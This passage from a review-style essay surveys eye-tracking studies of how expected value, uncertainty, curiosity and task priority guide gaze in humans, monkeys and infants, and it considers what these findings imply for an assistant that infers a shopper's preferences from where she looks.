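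This second explanation is incomplete. Wise and colleagues also analysed the next few seconds, when a square or a circle around each image showed people whether it would bring a shock. People could now learn something by looking, yet the coefficient for prior uncertainty was again −0.004. They looked longer at an image when it was going to bring a shock (0.10), when the outcome was worse than they had expected (0.07) and, more weakly, when the outcome was surprising in either direction (0.03, with an interval that only just excluded zero). Both studies therefore found that people looked longer at surprising outcomes. Perhaps prior uncertainty had no effect because people had at least two seconds to read two simple symbols, and didn't need to decide which to read. Wise and colleagues allow that uncertainty might matter more when attention is in greater demand, for example when the images themselves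 are hard to see.

### Equal averages and unequal certainty

In both of those studies, the measure of uncertainty came from a model of learning, so it would be wrong if the model were. An experimenter can avoid this problem by setting the payoffs directly. Ghazizadeh, Griggs and Hikosaka (2016), in *Ecological Origins of Object Salience*, trained four macaque monkeys on more than 300 abstract patterns each. For every monkey, 24 of the patterns always brought a medium amount of juice, and another 24 brought either a small or a large amount with equal probability. Training lasted more than five days. On a separate day, the monkeys saw four patterns at a time for three seconds and could look wherever they liked. Where they looked did not affect whether they got juice.

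The monkeys preferred to look at patterns with uncertain rewards over equally good patterns with certain ones, and at patterns with larger rewards over those with smaller ones. The researchers measured which pattern the first saccade went to, how often the eyes moved within a pattern, and how long they stayed on it. In their abstract, they report that saccades to objects and fixations within objects were biased from the outset, but they make no separate claim about total viewing time.

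A further comparison shows the effect of uncertainty more directly. One set of five patterns brought the large reward with probabilities of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent, and another set brought five fixed amounts rising in equal steps from small to large. Patterns at the same step had the same average reward, so subtracting the second set's looking scores from the first's removes the effect of the average. The remaining difference was extra looking at the middle probabilities, where the outcome was least predictable.

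The monkeys already knew that looking at one pattern over another during free viewing was not rewarded, so their preference must have come from what they had learned on earlier days. Patterns that had preceded a puff of air to the eye attracted gaze, while patterns that had preceded an eight-second delay repelled it, possibly because the monkeys found the delay less threatening. A shock is more like the air puff than the delay, so the attraction that Wise and colleagues found with shocks may not extend to every unpleasant outcome.

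People also look at unpredictable things when doing so costs them money. In *Uncertainty-Modulated Attentional Capture*, Pearson, Chong and colleagues had participants earn points by moving their eyes quickly to a diamond among circles. One or two of the circles were coloured, and the colour indicated how many points they might earn on that trial. Looking at a coloured circle only delayed the move to the diamond. In the first experiment, with 31 students, one colour meant 0 or 100 points with equal probability and another meant 40 or 60. Both averaged 50, but the standard deviation was 50 points for the first and 10 for the second. Participants looked at the more variable colour more often.

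The same thing happened in a second experiment, in which the more variable colour paid less on average. A third experiment paired both colours with the highest possible payoff equally often, so an association with the best prize could not explain the difference. Earlier experiments of this kind had found small to medium effects, in which the average difference between conditions was 0.36 to 0.58 times its standard deviation across people.

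These results are hard to reconcile with the simplest account of gaze as information gathering, in which people look at whatever is most informative about the current trial. On that account, people should prefer a colour that always means 50 points to one that means 0 or 100, because only the first shows exactly how many points they can earn. Pearson and colleagues propose that attention instead goes to things whose consequences people have not yet learned to predict, because studying them might reduce uncertainty in the future.

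In the Kalman filter, a person who has seen a colour many times knows its average payoff well, so s is close to zero however much the individual payoffs vary. That variation belongs to n, which looking can't reduce. The expected information gain of 0.5 ln(1 + s²/n²) would then be close to zero for both colours, and for equal s it would be lower for the more variable one. The uncertainty model can predict the opposite only if we assume that people treat random variation as a pattern they might still work out. In a similar earlier experiment, chance decided the payoffs, so there was nothing more to learn, but the participants didn't know that. An assistant would face the same issue with a brand of jam that varies from batch to batch, because the shopper might study every new jar closely even after she has a settled opinion of the brand.

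### Where the eye lands and how long it stays

Value and uncertainty may have different effects on how often people look at something and how long they keep looking. Koenig, Kadel and colleagues (2017), in *Reward Draws the Eye, Uncertainty Holds the Eye*, taught students that some colours paid 10 cents for a correct button press, some paid 1 cent, and some paid 0 or 10 cents at random. The random colours paid 5 cents on average. On either measure, they should rank between the other two if expected reward drives gaze, and highest if uncertainty does.

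The test was again a search for a diamond among circles, one of which was usually coloured. Search trials paid nothing. If people had learned that the colours no longer brought any money, the colours that had reliably paid 10 cents would have become the most surprising, and the experiment could not have separated value from uncertainty. To prevent this, Koenig and colleagues mixed search trials with paying trials and used slightly different shades in the two. They analysed 24 of the 33 students, excluding nine whose button presses were no better than chance.

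Colours with higher expected reward attracted the first fixation more often, and the eyes then stayed longer on colours with greater uncertainty. The researchers suggest that people process expected reward earlier than uncertainty. If so, an assistant should treat a quick glance towards a jar as better evidence of liking than a long stay on it, whereas an analyst who relies on dwell time would do the opposite.

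There are two reasons for caution. The students also didn't know which button was correct for the random colours, so they may have kept looking at them partly because they were unsure what to do. And since the average payoffs were 1, 5 and 10 cents, uncertainty could have drawn somewhat more looks to the random colours, and they would still have come second in how often people looked. Pearson and colleagues compared colours with equal average payoffs and did find that uncertainty affected how often people looked. Their colours also indicated the possible payoff of the trial in progress, while those of Koenig and colleagues appeared in trials with no possible payoff.

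Value can guide gaze from the first fixation. Cavanagh, Malalasekera and colleagues (2019), in *Visual fixation patterns during economic choice reflect covert valuation processes*, recorded two monkeys making more than 21,000 choices between pairs of symbols that stood for amounts or probabilities of reward. The monkeys chose with a joystick and could look wherever they liked. Their first fixations went more often to the better symbol, and began a median of 169 milliseconds after the symbols appeared for one monkey and 137 for the other. The monkeys must therefore have judged the symbols in peripheral vision.

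The effect depended on familiarity. The monkeys had seen some symbols more than a hundred times, while others were new that day. They learned each new symbol in ten practice trials and chose well between the new symbols almost from the start, but at first their first fixations went to the better and the worse symbol about equally often. Value came to guide first fixations only gradually over the session. A learner given only the first fixations from those early trials would have inferred no preference, although the monkeys' choices already showed one. Cavanagh and colleagues suggest that some studies of human choice may have found first fixations unrelated to value because the items were less familiar.

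When one symbol was old and the other new, the monkeys strongly tended to look at the new one first. They did not prefer to choose it, and one monkey slightly preferred the old one. If they had been looking to reduce their uncertainty about what the new symbols were worth, the tendency should have weakened as they got more practice with these symbols, but it hardly changed during the session. Novelty may therefore need its own term in a model of gaze, separate from s. Such a term would send the shopper's first glance to an unfamiliar jar whether or not she was inclined to buy it.

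### Changes within a single decision

All the experiments so far taught people or monkeys about the objects over many trials. In *Variability and Accessibility of Information Guide Gaze Dynamics in Decision-Making*, Lee, Tsetsos and colleagues had people start each trial knowing nothing about the options. A screen showed two streams of two-digit numbers, one on the left and one on the right, which changed three times a second. People had to decide which stream had the higher average. They could read only the stream they were looking at, and could take as long as they wanted.

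The researchers varied three properties of the streams independently. The averages differed by 4 or 8, and the standard deviation was 6 for one stream and 8 or 12 for the other. They also replaced 10 per cent of the numbers in one stream, and 20 or 30 per cent in the other, with meaningless pairs of letters. This last property, which they call accessibility, makes a stream slower to learn about without making its numbers more variable.

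Over whole trials, the 44 people analysed looked slightly more at the stream with the higher average (a coefficient of 0.05) and more at the stream with more letters (−0.11 for accessibility). Variability had no detectable effect. The researchers then divided each trial into quarters. In the first quarter, people looked more at the more variable stream (0.17), and the average had no significant effect. In the last quarter, they looked more at the stream with the higher average (0.05), and variability had no detectable effect. This roughly matches the prediction of Manohar and Husain's mixture that the weight on information falls during a decision while the weight on value rises, although the rise in the weight on value was only a trend in these data.

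Part of the early effect of variability (0.17) could come from how Lee and colleagues measured it. They calculated each stream's variability from the numbers a person had actually looked at. A small sample usually has a smaller standard deviation than a larger one from the same source, and a single number has no spread. A stream would therefore tend to have a higher measured variability if a person looked at it longer. The problem is worst in the first quarter, because people saw only about 27 readable numbers in an average trial. An analysis using the standard deviations that the experimenters had set would avoid it.

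The result for letters is easier to interpret, because it appeared in every analysis and makes practical sense. People read about as many numbers from streams with few letters as from streams with many (13.9 and 13.2 on average, not a significant difference). They apparently stayed longer on the stream with more letters to make up for seeing numbers less often.

### Looking where the decision pays

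In most of daily life, people are rewarded for what they do after looking rather than for where they look, and the best place to look may be worth little in itself. In *Optimal and human eye movements to clustered low value cues*, Eckstein, Schoonveld and colleagues (2015) designed a search task in which the best place to look could differ from the place worth the most points. People looked for a striped patch with slightly higher contrast than the others, which was equally likely to be in any of several marked places. Coloured rings showed how many points they would earn for finding it in each place. In the first experiment, the display lasted well under a second, and afterwards people said where the target had been. Only that answer earned points, which counted towards tickets in a lottery for $100.

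Eckstein and colleagues compared two rules for choosing the next fixation. Let v_i be the reward for finding the target in place i, and P_i the current probability that it is there. A searcher who looks at the highest expected value uses

score_i = v_i × P_i

An ideal searcher instead asks how much she can expect to earn from her final answer if she looks at a place k, which need not be a possible location of the target:

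score_k = Σ_i P_i × v_i × P(answer i | look at k, target at i)

The last factor depends on how well she can see place i while looking at k. The researchers measured this separately for each person by testing how contrast detection declined away from the centre of gaze, so they did not have to adjust the model to fit the eye movements. The ideal searcher plans only one fixation ahead.

For example, suppose a target could be in any of five places, each with a probability of 0.2. One place stands alone and is worth 30 points, and the other four are close together and worth 15 each. The expected value is 6 points for the lone place and 3 for each of the others, so an observer who follows the rule of highest expected value always looks at the lone place. Suppose that when she looks there, she correctly identifies a target at that place 90 per cent of the time and a target in the cluster 30 per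 cent of the time. She can expect 0.2 × (0.9 × 30 + 4 × 0.3 × 15) = 9 points. If she looks at the middle of the cluster instead, and the chances are 50 per cent for the lone place and 70 per cent for the others, she can expect 0.2 × (0.5 × 30 + 4 × 0.7 × 15) = 11.4 points. She should look at the cluster, because one fixation there covers four places.

The second experiment used six places, four of them clustered and worth little. Five of the seven people tested looked mainly towards the low-value cluster rather than the most valuable place, as the ideal searcher would. To check whether people looked at clusters regardless of reward, a third experiment kept the layout but changed the rewards so that the ideal searcher would often look at the high-value places. People differed in their strategies. In many cases this barely reduced their reward, because several patterns of looking earned nearly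 the same amount, but some people planned their eye movements poorly.

The sample was only seven people, but the task shows that the value model can fail even when people know every reward exactly and are trying to earn as much as they can. A learner using that model would infer that the four lower-reward places were worth more to these people than the higher-reward one. To avoid this mistake, it would have to know how the places were arranged and how well each person could see away from the centre of gaze. It would also need to allow for strategies almost as good as the best one, since two people with the same rewards can look in different places.

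### From laboratory coefficients to a shelf of jars

No single pair of weights for value and uncertainty fits all these tasks. The weight on uncertainty was close to zero before the shocks, but in the streams of numbers it seems to have been largest at the start of a decision and gone by the end. For snack choices, Callaway and colleagues calculate that the best strategy is to sample items whose estimated values are both high and uncertain, so the effect of each quantity depends on the other. The published coefficients don't carry over to a new setting, so an assistant can't rely on them as starting values for the mixture model's b_v and b_u.

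One obstacle is that Wise and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both standardised their predictors, so each coefficient describes the effect of a typical difference within that experiment. If Lee and colleagues had used streams with standard deviations of 6 and 30 instead of 6 and 12, people following the same rule could have produced a larger coefficient for variability. Differences in liking and familiarity on a supermarket shelf have their own range, which no experimenter set.

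The experiments also supplied the value and uncertainty of each object, which an assistant lacks. The researchers chose the payoff for each pattern or colour, and they used few enough objects to teach people about every one. A shopper has years of experience with some jars and none with others. To estimate her weights, a researcher could ask her, before she sees the shelf, to rate how much she expects to like each jar and how sure she is, and then test how well the two ratings predict where she looks.

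## Gaze when no object in view is worth more than another

A shopper looking for one jar on a crowded shelf fixates many others that she may not want. In Eckstein and colleagues' search task, finding the target earned more points in some places than in others. When the target is worth the same everywhere, the value model can't explain why people look at one place before another, so any pattern in their fixations must have another source. Such patterns appear in visual search and when people and monkeys wait for information they can't act on.

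### Searching for a hidden target

Najemnik and Geisler (2005), in *Optimal eye movement strategies in visual search*, worked out how a perfect searcher with human vision would move its eyes. The target was a small striped patch that could be at any of 85 places in a field of visual noise 15 degrees across. They first measured how well each observer could detect the patch at 25 places while looking at the centre. From this they estimated the target's visibility at any distance from the fovea, expressed as d', a signal-to-noise ratio.

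After several fixations, the ideal searcher's probability that the target is at place i is

p_i ∝ prior_i × exp(Σ_t d'²_(i,k(t)) × W_(i,k(t)))

Here k(t) is the place she looked at on fixation t, W measures how closely the picture at i resembled the target during that fixation, and d' is the visibility of place i from k(t), so places she could see well count for more. This form assumes that the noise changes between fixations. The published predictions use a more complicated form for a still picture. If the target is probable enough at one place, she stops and reports that place. Otherwise she follows the rule of Eckstein and colleagues' ideal searcher with all the rewards equal, and looks wherever will give her the best chance of then locating the target correctly.

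The ideal searcher often looks at the most probable location of the target, or near the middle of a group of probable locations. Sometimes it makes a long saccade to a region where the target probably isn't, because ruling that region out is the best way to raise the probabilities elsewhere. Najemnik and Geisler did not know whether people do this. If they do, a shopper may look at a corner of the shelf where she expects to find nothing, so that she can rule it out.

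People needed nearly as few fixations as the ideal searcher to find the target, across two levels of noise and six levels of visibility. They did far better than a simulated searcher that looked at random, even one that never looked at the same place twice. Their most common saccade length was about 3 degrees, like the ideal searcher's, while the random searcher's was about 7. People's fixations also formed a ring about 5 degrees from the centre of the display, as the ideal searcher's did. A simulated searcher that always looked at the place most likely to contain the target was only 0.5 to 2 fixations slower than the ideal, but its fixations did not form this ring.

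The two observers in this comparison were Najemnik and Geisler themselves. A third observer, who did not know the study's aims, searched about as well, but Najemnik and Geisler did not measure visibility for that person. The comparison also used totals and distributions, so it didn't test whether the model could predict each fixation from the ones before it.

The rule in *An information maximization model of eye movements* concerns uncertainty about the picture itself and needs no target. It predicted fixation locations better than a visual salience model or random looking did, but predicting the order of fixations would require further biological constraints. In *Where to look next?*, Renninger, Verghese and Coughlan (2007) tested the idea on people learning unfamiliar shapes to match later. The participants' fixations looked much like those of someone reducing total uncertainty about the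 shape. The order of the fixations, however, suggested a simpler rule, in which people look at the most uncertain spot without calculating what they would also learn about its surroundings.

### People who look where there is nothing to learn

A model can also match the number of fixations people need in a search without calculating information gain. Clarke and colleagues built one that picks each saccade at random from the saccades people tend to make when looking at that part of the display. People's searches may look optimal because evolution and experience have given them habits that usually work well, even if they never work out the best place to look.

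Nowakowska, Clarke and Hunt's *Human visual search behaviour is far from ideal* used displays with an easy half and a hard half to tell these accounts apart. People had to decide whether one line among many tilted 45 degrees to the right. The other lines varied widely in orientation on the hard side but were similar on the easy side, where a target would stand out even in peripheral vision. In a pilot study, people who kept their eyes on the centre of the display detected 96 per cent of targets on easy displays, but their accuracy on hard displays was close to chance. An ideal searcher would therefore never look at the easy side.

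Only one of the 14 participants came close to doing this. On average, participants made about half their fixations on each side, and when there was no target, each fixation on the easy side added about 360 milliseconds to the search. A second experiment, also with 14 people, included displays that were easy or hard throughout. People made about seven eye movements before deciding that an easy display had no target, although they hardly needed any. They seem to have been checking what they could already see. This habit did not explain all of the waste, because searches of the mixed displays took 21 per cent longer than the average of the easy and hard ones. That suggests people also divided their fixations badly between the two halves.

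Morvan and Maloney (2012), in *Human Visual Search Does Not Maximize the Post-Saccadic Probability of Identifying Targets*, reduced the problem to a single saccade. Observers chose to look at one of three boxes in a row, and a target then appeared in the left or the right box. They had to say whether a dot in it was near the top or the bottom. Let ψ(d) be the probability of a correct answer when the target is a distance d from the centre of gaze, and δ the distance between neighbouring boxes. Then

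P(correct | look at centre) = ψ(δ)

P(correct | look at one side) = 0.5 ψ(0) + 0.5 ψ(2δ)

When the boxes are far apart, an observer looking at a side box is right every time the target appears there and half the time otherwise, which comes to 75 per cent overall. She should therefore look at the centre box if she would be right more than 75 per cent of the time from there. None of the observers changed strategy as the spacing changed, even though they earned money for correct answers.

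The money may have been too little to motivate them, since it was spread over thousands of trials. James, Reuther and colleagues (2019), in *Inefficient Eye Movements*, turned the task into a game in which 18 students won fish for a penguin by answering correctly. The players were 5.4 per cent more successful than a group without the game (95 per cent interval 1.4 to 9.4). To test whether the players had chosen better places to look, the researchers calculated how often each person should have been right given where they looked and how well they could see. The groups did not differ on this measure, so the players did better because they tried harder to see the dot or pressed the wrong key less often. The researchers told a third group where to look, and it did 11.3 per cent better than the group without the game.

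People search some kinds of display efficiently. *Search strategies vary between different types of stimuli* (Nowakowska, Clarke and colleagues, 2019) replaced the lines with computer desktop icons, and every participant searched efficiently, even when the icons were too pixelated to recognise. With simple polygons, they became less efficient again. Some search that looks inefficient may also be sensible. *Human visual search follows a suboptimal Bayesian strategy* points out that the ideal models assume unlimited memory and ignore the effort of moving the eyes, and that long saccades are less accurate than short ones.

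This is a problem for a reward learner that assumes optimal sampling. Suppose its model gives a look at the easy side a probability of 0.05 if the person values targets on both sides equally, and 0.5 if she values targets on the easy side more. After two such looks, the odds that she values the easy side more are 100 times higher. The learner would soon have inferred this preference for most of Nowakowska and colleagues' participants, although nothing in the task made a target on the easy side worth more.

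The learner can estimate the inverse temperature b for each person and each kind of display, so that it infers little from looks that are close to random. Estimating b would not be enough for everyone. *Does precrastination explain why some observers are suboptimal* reports that some people search almost optimally, some behave randomly and some favour the wrong side. A low b fits the random searchers, but only a negative b would fit the last group. The learner would also need terms for habits such as preferring short saccades.

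### News that changes nothing

Visual search still has a practical purpose, because finding the target earns points or ends the trial. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, removed this purpose. Two monkeys chose between two coloured targets by looking at one, and a few seconds later received a large or small drink of water with equal probability, whichever target they had chosen. Choosing one colour brought up a symbol that showed which drink was coming, while choosing the other brought up a random symbol. One monkey chose the informative colour about 80 per cent of the time and the other nearly always.

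Knowing the size of the drink might have helped the monkeys prepare to enjoy it. To control for this, the researchers ran a second task in which the monkeys always learned the size well before the water came, and chose only whether to learn it immediately or after a delay. The monkeys preferred to learn it immediately, and when the researchers swapped the meanings of the colours, the monkeys switched their choices. A learner that used the value model on these eye movements would infer that the informative colour brought more water.

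Such choices do not show why the monkeys wanted the information. They might have disliked being uncertain, or enjoyed seeing the symbol for a large drink more than they minded seeing the other one. *Intrinsically motivated oculomotor exploration guided by uncertainty reduction and conditioned reinforcement* (Daddaoua, Lopes and Gottlieb, 2016) separated these motives. A first cue told two monkeys that the chance of a reward was 0, 50 or 100 per cent. Three blank squares then appeared, and one hid a second cue that showed whether the reward was coming. A monkey could uncover a square by looking at it for 300 milliseconds. The reward depended only on the first cue and arrived at a fixed time, so the monkeys could ignore the squares without losing any reward.

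Both monkeys searched most after the 50 per cent cue, when the second cue could resolve their uncertainty. They also searched much more after the 100 per cent cue than after the 0 per cent cue, although neither left any uncertainty. In a simplified version of the researchers' model, resolving the uncertainty is worth e and seeing a good cue is worth g, so finding the second cue is worth e + g/2 after a 50 per cent cue, g after a 100 per cent cue, and nothing after a 0 per cent cue. The observed order requires both terms, with e greater than g/2. If g were zero, the monkeys would have searched equally little after the 0 and 100 per cent cues, and if e were zero, they would have searched most after the 100 per cent cue.

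The monkeys did not seem to think they had to search for their reward. After a 100 per cent cue, they licked in anticipation whether or not they had found the second cue. After a 50 per cent cue, one monkey uncovered no squares in 8.6 per cent of trials, and the other in 56.5 per cent. In the simulations, this difference came mainly from a higher penalty for looking and noisier choices in the second monkey, while the weights on information and good cues were similar for both. Two shoppers could likewise be equally curious about a jar but spend very different amounts of time looking at it.

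Curiosity can affect when people move their eyes without changing how long each fixation lasts. Baranes, Oudeyer and Gottlieb (2015), in *Eye movements reveal epistemic curiosity in human observers*, gave 20 people 120 trials with trivia questions. Participants rated how curious they were about each question and how confident they were that they knew the answer. An empty box then appeared for 1.5 seconds where the answer would be. When people were more curious, they looked at the box sooner, whether their confidence was high or low. The number and duration of their fixations did not change significantly.

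The researchers then trained a program to predict from gaze whether someone had given the lowest or the highest curiosity rating. It was right about 70 per cent of the time when they pooled everyone's data, and 65 per cent for people whose data it had not been trained on. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The most useful measurements came mainly from the period before the answer appeared. After it appeared, people looked longer when they had been more curious, less confident or more surprised. These states went together, so the researchers could not tell which was responsible.

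### What infants' looking time measures

Infants can't rate what they see, so developmental psychologists have long relied on looking time, which they interpret in several ways. If an infant looks longer at one of two pictures side by side, researchers often say that she prefers it. If she looks longer at an event that seems physically impossible, such as a toy passing through a wall, they may say that she is surprised. If she looks less and less at a repeated picture and then longer at a new one, they conclude that she had learned the old one and can tell the two apart.

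In *The Goldilocks Effect*, Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012) showed sequences of events to infants of seven and eight months and found that they were most likely to look away when an event was either very predictable or very unpredictable. The study measured how surprising each event was as −log p, where p is the probability a learning model assigned to the event. The result suggests that infants don't simply look longer at whatever surprises them more. Buyalskaya and Camerer, in *The neuroeconomics of epistemic curiosity*, describe a Goldilocks pattern in human curiosity at other stages of life.

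Infants might look away from very unpredictable sequences because they are learning nothing from them. In *Infants tailor their attention to maximize learning*, Poli, Serino and colleagues (2020) measured learning separately from surprise, as the amount each event changed an ideal learner's beliefs. For example, suppose a shape can appear in any of four places, and the learner starts by counting each place once. The first appearance has a probability of 0.25, so its surprise is 2 bits. It changes the predicted probabilities to 0.4 for that place and 0.2 for each of the others, a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.078 bits. Once each count has reached 25, the next appearance still has a surprise of 2 bits, but the divergence is only 0.0002 bits. The eight-month-old infants tended to look away when they had little left to learn.

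Cao, Raz and colleagues (2023) explain looking time as noisy sampling. In their model, a viewer keeps taking samples of a picture while the expected information gain justifies it. The model reproduces the decline in looking at a repeated picture and the recovery for a new one, and they tested it on adults in a task based on those for infants. Under the uncertainty model's formula with n = 1, a viewer whose uncertainty s is 2 expects to gain 0.80, 0.29, 0.18 and 0.13 nats from successive samples. If she could gain 0.15 by looking elsewhere, she would take three samples and leave. If s were 0.2, she would expect to gain only 0.02 from the first sample and would not stay at all. She would therefore look longer at an unfamiliar picture because she was more uncertain about it, whether or not she liked it more.

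A preference for moderate uncertainty can affect what animals do as well as where they look. In *Intrinsic recreation of moderately uncertain events in macaques* (Iki, Iwaoki and colleagues, 2026), Japanese macaques pressed buttons that made a puppet appear in more or less predictable places, with no reward for either. When the monkeys could perceive the difference, their choices shifted towards the moderately unpredictable button. This is some evidence that such looking reflects a motive to seek something, which people sometimes doubt because infants and animals often do not act on what they look at longer.

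### Whether knowing is itself a reward

These choices support an objection to the argument so far. If monkeys will work for information, perhaps it is a reward like any other, and curiosity is a preference that IRL ought to recover. In Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka's experiment, dopamine neurons that responded to the promise of more water also responded to the promise of information, and did so more strongly in the monkey that chose information more often. *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* notes that some animals appear willing to give up part of a reward to learn about it early. A reward function can also assign a value to the outcome "she finds out what is in the jar", just as it can to any other outcome.

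The objection is right that looking can reveal a preference, but the preference may be for knowing about an object and not for having it. A learner can represent the two separately:

reward = h_i × (1 if she gets item i, otherwise 0) + λ × (information gained about i)

where h_i is what having the item is worth and λ is what each nat of information is worth to her in itself. For the three jars in the earlier example, suppose having them really is worth what she expects, which is 5 for her usual jam, 4 for the new flavour and 1 for the pickle. With λ = 1, one look at each brings her 0.02, 0.35 and 0.80. The order is reversed. A learner that allowed only one number per jar would have to reconcile purchases of the jam with long looks at the pickle, and would get both wrong to some degree.

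An assistant that recommends or buys things for her needs to estimate h. If it bought the pickle because she had enjoyed satisfying her curiosity about the label, she would own a jar she didn't want. An assistant that chooses articles or trivia questions for her would have more use for λ. Reward maps that researchers learn from search fixations describe what is worth looking at, not what the searcher would like to own.

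The two can still be hard to separate. Daddaoua and colleagues' monkeys looked longer at good cues than at bad ones, so the pleasure of having something can spread to looking at it, and a long look may be partly evidence about h. Options with the same average payoff also aren't necessarily worth the same to the animal. When Ghazizadeh and colleagues' monkeys could choose between the juice from an uncertain pattern and the juice from an equally good certain one, they all chose the uncertain pattern more than 79 per cent of the time, so their extra looks at uncertain patterns may partly reflect a taste for gambling.

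Asking people what they want to know after their payoffs are settled avoids this difficulty. In *Diverse motives for human curiosity*, Kobayashi, Ravaioli and colleagues (2019) gave participants prizes from two lotteries and let them reveal only one. Both prizes counted towards their pay whichever they revealed, so their choice showed what they wanted to know and could not be an attempt to get the larger prize. An assistant could do something similar by offering to tell the shopper more about one of two jars already in her basket. To learn h, it would do better to watch her choose between jars she knows well.

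## Gaze in driving, walking and navigation

A driver who glances at her speedometer probably does so because she needs the number to decide how hard to press the pedal, not because she is curious about it. While she reads it, she can't look closely at the car in front. Such conflicts are common in driving and walking, because several tasks need information from different places and the fovea can point at only one of them at a time.

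### A separate estimate for each task

Much of the research on this problem builds on Sprague and Ballard's model in *Eye Movements for Reward Maximization*. They simulated a walker with three tasks: staying on the pavement, avoiding obstacles and picking up litter. The walker earns one unit of reward for each time step on the pavement, four for each step without a collision and two for each piece of litter. For each task, it learns separate Q values for turning left, turning right and going straight on. It then adds up each action's Q values across the three tasks and takes the action with the highest total.

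The walker also keeps a separate estimate of the facts that matter for each task, such as the distance and angle to the nearest obstacle. Every 300 milliseconds it can look on behalf of one task. A Kalman filter makes that task's estimate more precise, while the other two estimates drift and become less certain. The walker looks on behalf of the task whose uncertainty is likely to cost it most:

loss_b = E_b[max_a Q(a | s_b)] − max_a E[Q(a)]

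Here Q(a) is the total value of action a over all the tasks, s_b is the true state of task b, and E_b averages over the possible values of s_b, with the other tasks held at their current estimates. The first term is the return the walker could expect if it knew s_b before acting, and the second is the return from acting on its current beliefs.

In a single time step, a walker might face a 0.2 chance that an obstacle lies straight ahead. Going straight on earns 1 for staying on the pavement and another 4 if the way is clear, which averages 4.2. Stepping off the pavement avoids the obstacle and earns 4, so without looking, the walker should go straight on. If it looks first, it can step off when the obstacle is there and earn 4, or go straight on when the way is clear and earn 5, which averages 4.8. The look is worth the difference of 0.6. If the walker doesn't know whether an obstacle far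 to one side is three or five metres away, a look is worth nothing, because it would go straight on in either case.

This is the value-of-information rule with tasks in place of jars. In a simple case it reduces to priority-weighted uncertainty. Suppose a driver wants to travel at speed g and loses w(x − g)² in reward when her speed is x. If she knows x, she can correct it exactly and lose nothing. With only an estimate whose standard deviation is s, the best she can do is correct the estimate, which leaves an expected loss of w × s². A look at the speedometer is therefore worth w × s² to her, which is her uncertainty s² weighted by the priority w.

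In the simulations, this rule earned 0.034 more reward per step than making eye movements for each task in turn, an improvement of 3.6 per cent when reward is measured from what the walker would earn by acting at random. The advantage shrank when Sprague and Ballard blocked a third or two thirds of the eye movements. They did not test people, and said only experiments could show whether people look this way.

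### Driving with an unsteady speed

Sullivan, Johnson and colleagues (2012), in *The role of uncertainty and reward on eye movements*, ran such an experiment in a driving simulator. Students wearing a head-mounted display had to follow a red car at a distance of two car lengths and also drive at exactly 40 miles an hour. The experimenters told them which task mattered more. In half the drives, the software added random noise to the accelerator signal five times a second, so the speed could vary by as much as 18 kilometres an hour while the driver held the pedal still. Each student drove in all four combinations of instruction and noise, without being told about the noise.

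When speed was the more important task, noise raised the speedometer's share of looking time from 24 to 34 per cent. Looks at it became 160 milliseconds longer on average, and the interval between them fell from 2.3 to 1.6 seconds. The extra time came from the car in front, whose share fell from 68 to 58 per cent. When following the car was more important, the speedometer's share averaged 11 per cent, and noise had no detectable effect on any of these measures.

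This interaction is hard to explain with a mixture model that simply adds a term for a task's importance to a term for its uncertainty. In such a model, the same added uncertainty multiplies the odds of looking at the speedometer by the same factor whatever the task's importance. A rise from 24 to 34 per cent multiplies the odds by 1.63. Applied to a starting share of 11 per cent, that factor gives about 17 per cent, a rise that did not appear. If importance multiplies uncertainty instead, and speed has a quarter of its former weight, the share rises only to about 12 per cent, which 16 drivers could easily fail to reveal. (The comparison is rough, since it uses group averages. Even the additive model predicts a smaller rise in percentage points from a lower starting share, so the significant interaction alone would not rule it out.)

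Salience can't easily explain the result either, because the needle was just as jumpy under both instructions. But the weighted account doesn't easily explain why drivers told to give priority to following did not look more at the car in front, even though the noise also made it harder to keep a steady distance from it. Sullivan and colleagues suggest that the distance changed too gradually for the drivers to notice the added uncertainty, while the speedometer showed it several times a second. These drivers were also already directing about 84 per cent of their gaze at the car, which left little room for an increase.

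The result also depends on the sample. The researchers excluded eight of the 24 students with usable recordings because they had looked at the speedometer fewer than seven times in at least one drive. These students may have judged their speed from the motion of the scene. A learner that interpreted few looks at the speedometer as a lack of interest in speed could therefore have been wrong about a third of the drivers.

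### A threshold for each task

Two years later, *Predicting human visuomotor behaviour in a driving task* (Johnson, Sullivan and colleagues, 2014) turned the idea into a model that produces sequences of looks, and compared it with these drivers. The simulated driver has three modules, one each for holding a speed, following the car in front and staying in lane. Each module steers or changes speed to bring its estimate back to a target value.

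Module i has an uncertainty σ_i, which grows at a rate set by a noise parameter for as long as the driver looks elsewhere. It also has a threshold ρ_i, the amount of uncertainty the driver will tolerate in that task. A low threshold means a high priority. Every 300 milliseconds the model chooses one module at random to receive new information, with probabilities

P(look for module i) = exp(σ_i − ρ_i) / Σ_j exp(σ_j − ρ_j)

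The chosen module's uncertainty falls while the other modules' uncertainty keeps growing, and the model chooses again. Consecutive choices of the same module count as one look.

For example, suppose the speed module has an uncertainty of 1.5 and a threshold of 1, so its score is 0.5, and the other two modules each have a score of −1 because their uncertainties are 1 below their thresholds. The probability of a look at the speedometer is then 0.69. If that look reduces the uncertainty about speed to 0.1 while the other two uncertainties grow by 0.1, all three scores are −0.9 and each module has a one in three chance of getting the next look. Because the rule is probabilistic, even a minor task sometimes gets a look before its uncertainty reaches the threshold.

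The score subtracts the threshold from the uncertainty, so for any single choice the rule is as additive as the mixture model. The interaction comes from the way uncertainty builds up between looks. In a simplified model, the driver looks as soon as uncertainty reaches the threshold ρ, and each look removes all the uncertainty, which then grows by n per second. She therefore looks n/ρ times a second. Raising n from 0.4 to 0.6 adds 0.2 looks a second with a threshold of 1 but only 0.05 with a threshold of 4, although the increase is 50% in both cases. In this model, noise therefore has a smaller effect on a low-priority task, but still has some effect. Johnson and colleagues also report a smaller effect of noise in their low-priority tasks.

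Johnson and colleagues judged the fit by comparing the distribution of look durations with the average for the human drivers, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. The average divergence was 1.06 for individual drivers and 1.60 for the model, so the model was not much further from the average than a typical person. With priorities alone, the divergence rose to 4.43. Two models based on visual salience and on a tendency to look at the centre of the display predicted far too few looks at the car in front. The comparison did not include a model with uncertainty and no priorities, so these figures support the uncertainty term more directly than the thresholds. The parameters were also set to imitate this experiment, which makes the fit a weaker test than a prediction about new drivers would be.

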